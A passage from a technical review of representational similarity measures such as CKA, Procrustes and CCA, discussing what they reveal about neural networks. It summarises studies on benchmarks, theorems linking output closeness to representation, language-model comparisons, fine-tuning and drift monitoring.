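The first term rewards predictions that rise and fall with the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are $X^\top z/n$, so the predictions are $Kz/n$, where $K$ is the layer's Gram matrix. The same procedure on the reference gives $Lz/n$, and the inner product of the two sets of predictions is $z^\top KLz/n^2$. If we draw the targets at random, with variance 1 and no correlation between inputs, the average of this inner product is

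$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z^\top KLz}{n^2}\right] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

This is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant. Dividing by the typical size of each set of predictions gives CKA itself.

CKA is therefore an average agreement between readouts whose weights are penalised, and this penalty makes the readouts rely most on features with high variance. Take the earlier example in which the reference multiplies one of 100 features by 10, and let the target be the sum of that feature and one other. The two features contribute equally to the layer's readout, but the stretched one contributes 100 times as much as the other to the reference's readout, so the cosine between their predictions is 0.71. Ordinary least squares would recover the target perfectly from either space. If the penalty is on the size of the predictions instead, the same derivation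 gives a CCA measure, which is 1 in this example.

The targets are also unusual because their values are uncorrelated across inputs. Two nearly identical photographs can have unrelated target values, whereas real labels tend to be the same for similar inputs. A researcher who cares about one task can compute $z^\top KLz$ for that task alone. In the deleted-feature example, this value is 0 when the target is the missing feature.

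Procrustes distance is stricter because a small value guarantees that the readouts agree closely. Close agreement between readouts guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two Gram matrices has few effective dimensions. With both matrices scaled to trace 1, the largest possible Procrustes distance is 1.41. If the readouts' predictions are 0.05 apart on average, the Procrustes distance is at most 0.27 when the difference between the matrices has two effective dimensions, and at most 0.71 when it has 100.

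### Nearly identical predictions from unrelated representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks that behave alike must have similar representations. It covers models that score each label by the inner product of the input's final representation and a vector for that label, then turn the scores into probabilities. Most classifiers and language models have this form.

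If two such models have the same width, give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and have vectors that span the whole space, then an invertible linear map must connect their final representations. The theorem, presented at NeurIPS 2025, shows that such a map is no longer guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

An example with five classes shows why. The first network places classes A, B, C, D and E in that order around a circle of radius 1, at equal angles. The second places them in the order A, D, B, E, C. In both, the vector for each label points at its own class and has length $\rho$. With $\rho = 10$, both networks give the correct class a probability of 99.8%. Their outputs differ only in which wrong classes are more likely, and the KL divergence between them is 0.02. With $\rho = 20$, the divergence falls to 0.00004.

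The representations do not depend on $\rho$. Their mean cosine and CKA are both 0, no rotation raises the mean cosine, and the best linear map between them explains none of the variance. Yet a linear classifier fitted to either network identifies all five classes perfectly. A linear readout can separate A and B from the other three classes only in the first network, where A and B are neighbours. In the second, D lies between them, so no straight line separates the two groups.

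Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on the same principle. As they lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a CCA measure that is 1 whenever an invertible linear map connects two spaces, never exceeded 0.001.

Their experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem, that equally good networks can have different representations. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final representations. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, while the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. Each class also has very few neighbours when ten classes share two dimensions, a restriction that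 a wider layer might remove.

Closeness under a stricter measure of output difference does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on log-probabilities, in which very unlikely labels still count. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is their width. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768. The distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. The bound applies only to the final layer, and no comparable result exists for earlier layers.

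The theorem gives another reason why the fall in last-layer CKA in the 4-bit Nemotron model may have been harmless. That model was trained to match the original's output probabilities, which it can do even if its representations differ considerably from the original's.

### ReSi: two kinds of ground truth

A benchmark that ranks similarity measures needs networks whose true similarity is known, but there is no general way to determine it. Klabunde and colleagues use two substitutes in the ReSi benchmark. *Grounding by prediction* assumes that networks with different predictions have different representations. *Grounding by design* trains groups of networks under different conditions and assumes that networks resemble others in their own group more than those in other groups.

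| Test | Grounding | What a good measure should reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Prediction | Differences in accuracy between networks trained from different seeds |
| Output | Prediction | Differences in those networks' predictions for individual inputs |
| Random labels | Design | The share of training labels that were random |
| Shortcuts | Design | How reliably an artificial cue gave away the label |
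| Augmentation | Design | How heavily the training inputs were altered |
| Layer order | Design | The distance between layers of one network |

ReSi applies these tests to 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It omits the plain per-sample cosine, since separately trained networks have no common coordinates, but includes the mean cosine after a fitted rotation. The table gives the ranks of five of the 24 measures by their median result over all tests. Distance correlation resembles CKA but uses distances between samples instead of inner products.

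| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean cosine after a fitted rotation | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The ranks vary widely from test to test, so even distance correlation is not a safe default. For BERT models fine-tuned to classify sentiment, CKA's correlation with differences in individual outputs was 0.48, but its correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06. Two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different sentences, so accuracy is a crude measure of how similar they are. In the shortcut test, CKA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap all separated the groups of image networks perfectly, but on BERT, CKA scored only 0.38 out of 1 and neighbour overlap 0.64.

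Each kind of grounding rests on an assumption that can fail. If two networks' predictions differ, the cause may be the final classifier rather than the representation. If the predictions agree, a low similarity score may still be correct, as the theorem of Nielsen and colleagues shows. With grounding by design, two networks trained under different conditions might still learn the same thing. Klabunde and colleagues checked the networks' accuracy to make this less likely, but accuracy cannot rule it out.

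### Behavioural agreement between vision models

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. For each model they trained a linear readout, usually on the layer before the output, and recorded its decisions on new images. They measured how far every two models agreed in their decisions and mistakes, and correlated this agreement with eight measures of representational similarity. The correlations they highlight are:

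| Measure | Correlation with behavioural agreement |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis (rank correlation of pairwise dissimilarities) | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (ridge regression on held-out inputs) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear regression can succeed by amplifying a faint feature, which may explain why it did so badly even though the behaviour came from linear readouts. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones well. A readout trained on a limited number of images depends more on the size of each feature, which CKA and Procrustes also reflect.

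The figures for CKA and Procrustes probably overstate how well these measures work among trained models. The collection included untrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet and two transformers, and any measure that separates trained networks from untrained ones will correlate with behaviour. Procrustes separated the two groups best, by 3.7 standard deviations on average, against less than 0.6 for CCA and linear predictivity. The ReSi results suggest that the 0.70 correlation would be lower if the analysis were repeated on trained models alone. The networks in ReSi differed only in their random seed, and CKA's correlations with output differences were 0.30, 0.48 and 0.58 in the three published examples.

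This study is more about what information can be decoded from the models than about whether they use it. The readouts were new, so similar decisions show that the same linear decoder works on both models. The original networks had never made those decisions on datasets such as faces and flowers.

### Language models that agree about the question

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested all three claims on language models. They used a core set of 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two of about 70 billion to check the effect of size. Each model answered 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question and computed CKA between every pair of models.

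The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Small samples raise CKA, but under the formula $p/(p+n)$ for unrelated data, this difference in sample size could explain at most about 0.03 of the 0.067 gap. In four models without instruction tuning, the gap was larger (0.962 and 0.827), even though there were more hard problems than easy ones. In mathematics, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

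High CKA did not indicate shared success. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Untrained models also had higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), so architecture alone can produce a high score.

Usama and Chang then split each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode questions alike but reason differently. One vector per question, recorded before the model starts answering, is weak evidence for that conclusion. Late layers also prepare the next token for each model's own vocabulary, which could make them differ even if the models reason alike. Elsewhere, the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with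 0.274.

A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%, so the models share only a little decodable information about correctness.

To test whether the models use the information that the probe decoded, Usama and Chang removed the directions the probe relied on. On the five problems that every model solved, this changed 1.5% of about 70 answers, or roughly one answer. On the 224 easier problems, it changed 5.5%. These low rates show that the models hardly need those directions, but the directions predict whether an answer will be right, not what the answer is. A model could therefore depend heavily on a shared representation of the question and still give the same answers after the removal.

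### Layers that change and layers that matter

Fine-tuning raises the same issue within one model, since the layers that change most need not be the ones its behaviour most depends on. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares representational change with causal importance in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

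*Edge attribution patching* measures importance by estimating how much the model's answer depends on each connection between two components. It runs the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. For each connection, it then multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer.

Because this is only an estimate, the researchers checked it by replacing the activations on the 400 highest-scoring connections with those from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% when they did the same to 400 random connections. The ranking is therefore informative, but the large drop from random replacements shows that interventions can easily cause general damage.

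Important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. A low CKA or cosine with the base model is therefore a poor guide to which layers a fine-tuned model relies on for its task. But the result does not show which changes produced the improvement, because a layer can be essential to the task even if fine-tuning did not alter it. A more direct test would be to restore each layer's original weights in turn and measure how much of the gain disappears.

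The same paper's conclusion that early layers hold little information about the task may depend on its choice of readout. It applies the logit lens to each layer and gets poor results in the early ones. Decoders trained for each layer might succeed there, as Balef and colleagues' decoders did in tabular models.

### Drift scores as a warning of lost accuracy

Someone monitoring a deployed model may only need a score that falls before accuracy does. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared CKA and Procrustes with a measure called Shesha for this purpose. In its basic form, Shesha randomly splits a layer's neurons in half, ranks all pairs of inputs by cosine distance within each half, and correlates the two rankings. To compare two models, it correlates the ranked distances in one with those in the other.

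Raju reports that CKA, Procrustes and Shesha predict accuracy loss about equally well but register changes at different times. In 26 sentence-embedding models with gradually increasing noise, Shesha was the first to change by 5% in 73% of models, and CKA was never first. In 124 cases where a change to the weights reduced accuracy by less than one point, Procrustes gave a false alarm 38.7% of the time and Shesha 6.5%.

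Much of this could be due to the measures' different scales. If the 5% threshold applies to the usual Procrustes distance between matrices with Frobenius norm 1, it corresponds to a Procrustes similarity of 0.99875, so almost any change will cross it. Setting each measure's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate would make the comparison fairer.

The same caution applies to Raju's comparison of 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, where average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. These percentages are not directly comparable, because one measures a fall in a rank correlation and the other a fall in CKA. Each comparison also used only 50 prompts. With 50 inputs and 2,048 neurons, ordinary CKA is about 0.98 even between unrelated Gaussian data, which leaves little room for drift to lower the score. Raju attributes Shesha's advantage partly to its sensitivity to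 rotation, but rotating the whole space does not change the cosine distances used in this comparison.

A second part of the study shows the limits of scores computed without labels. Raju trained a sentiment probe on each of 35 embedding models, then shifted the embeddings along the probe's direction and recorded how far its accuracy fell. The basic Shesha score had a correlation of only 0.10 with this drop, while a version that compares the distances with the sentiment labels had a correlation of 0.96. However, the experiment measured the behaviour of a probe, not of a model that generates text.

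### What probes, fitted readouts and interventions add

| Test | What it adds to CKA or cosine | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for a named variable | Shows whether a simple decoder can recover that variable | Relies on a correlated cue; misses information in a non-linear form; looks good only because one outcome is common |
| Readout fitted to each layer | Separates missing information from information the model's own head cannot read | Does computation that the layer has not done; has too little training data to match the original head |
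| Intervention on the representation | Shows whether changing the information changes the output | Disturbs unrelated information; produces activations the network never normally receives; leaves a second copy intact |

The main weakness of both similarity scores is that they don't test for any particular information. A probe does, which is why Ding and colleagues used one in their deletion test on BERT. Probe results have to be compared with the right baseline, as the 66% and 62.9% in Usama and Chang's study show. Training the same probe on shuffled labels gives a further check, because a probe flexible enough to memorise its training data will fit the shuffled labels too.

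Of these tests, only an intervention directly measures whether the network uses a feature, but a null result is easy to misread as evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a feature, each equal to 1 or −1, and the next layer takes the sign of their sum. Setting one copy to 0 never changes the output, even though the output depends entirely on the feature. That dependence disappears only when both copies are set to 0.

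Large effects also need controls. Usama and Chang found that switching off a single attention head could change up to 63% of a model's answers, but this shows only that the head matters in general. A more specific test is to replace the activations in the chosen directions with those from another input, which keeps their values realistic. If the answer moves towards the one that fits the other input, and replacing the same number of random directions doesn't have this effect, the network is using what the chosen directions encode.
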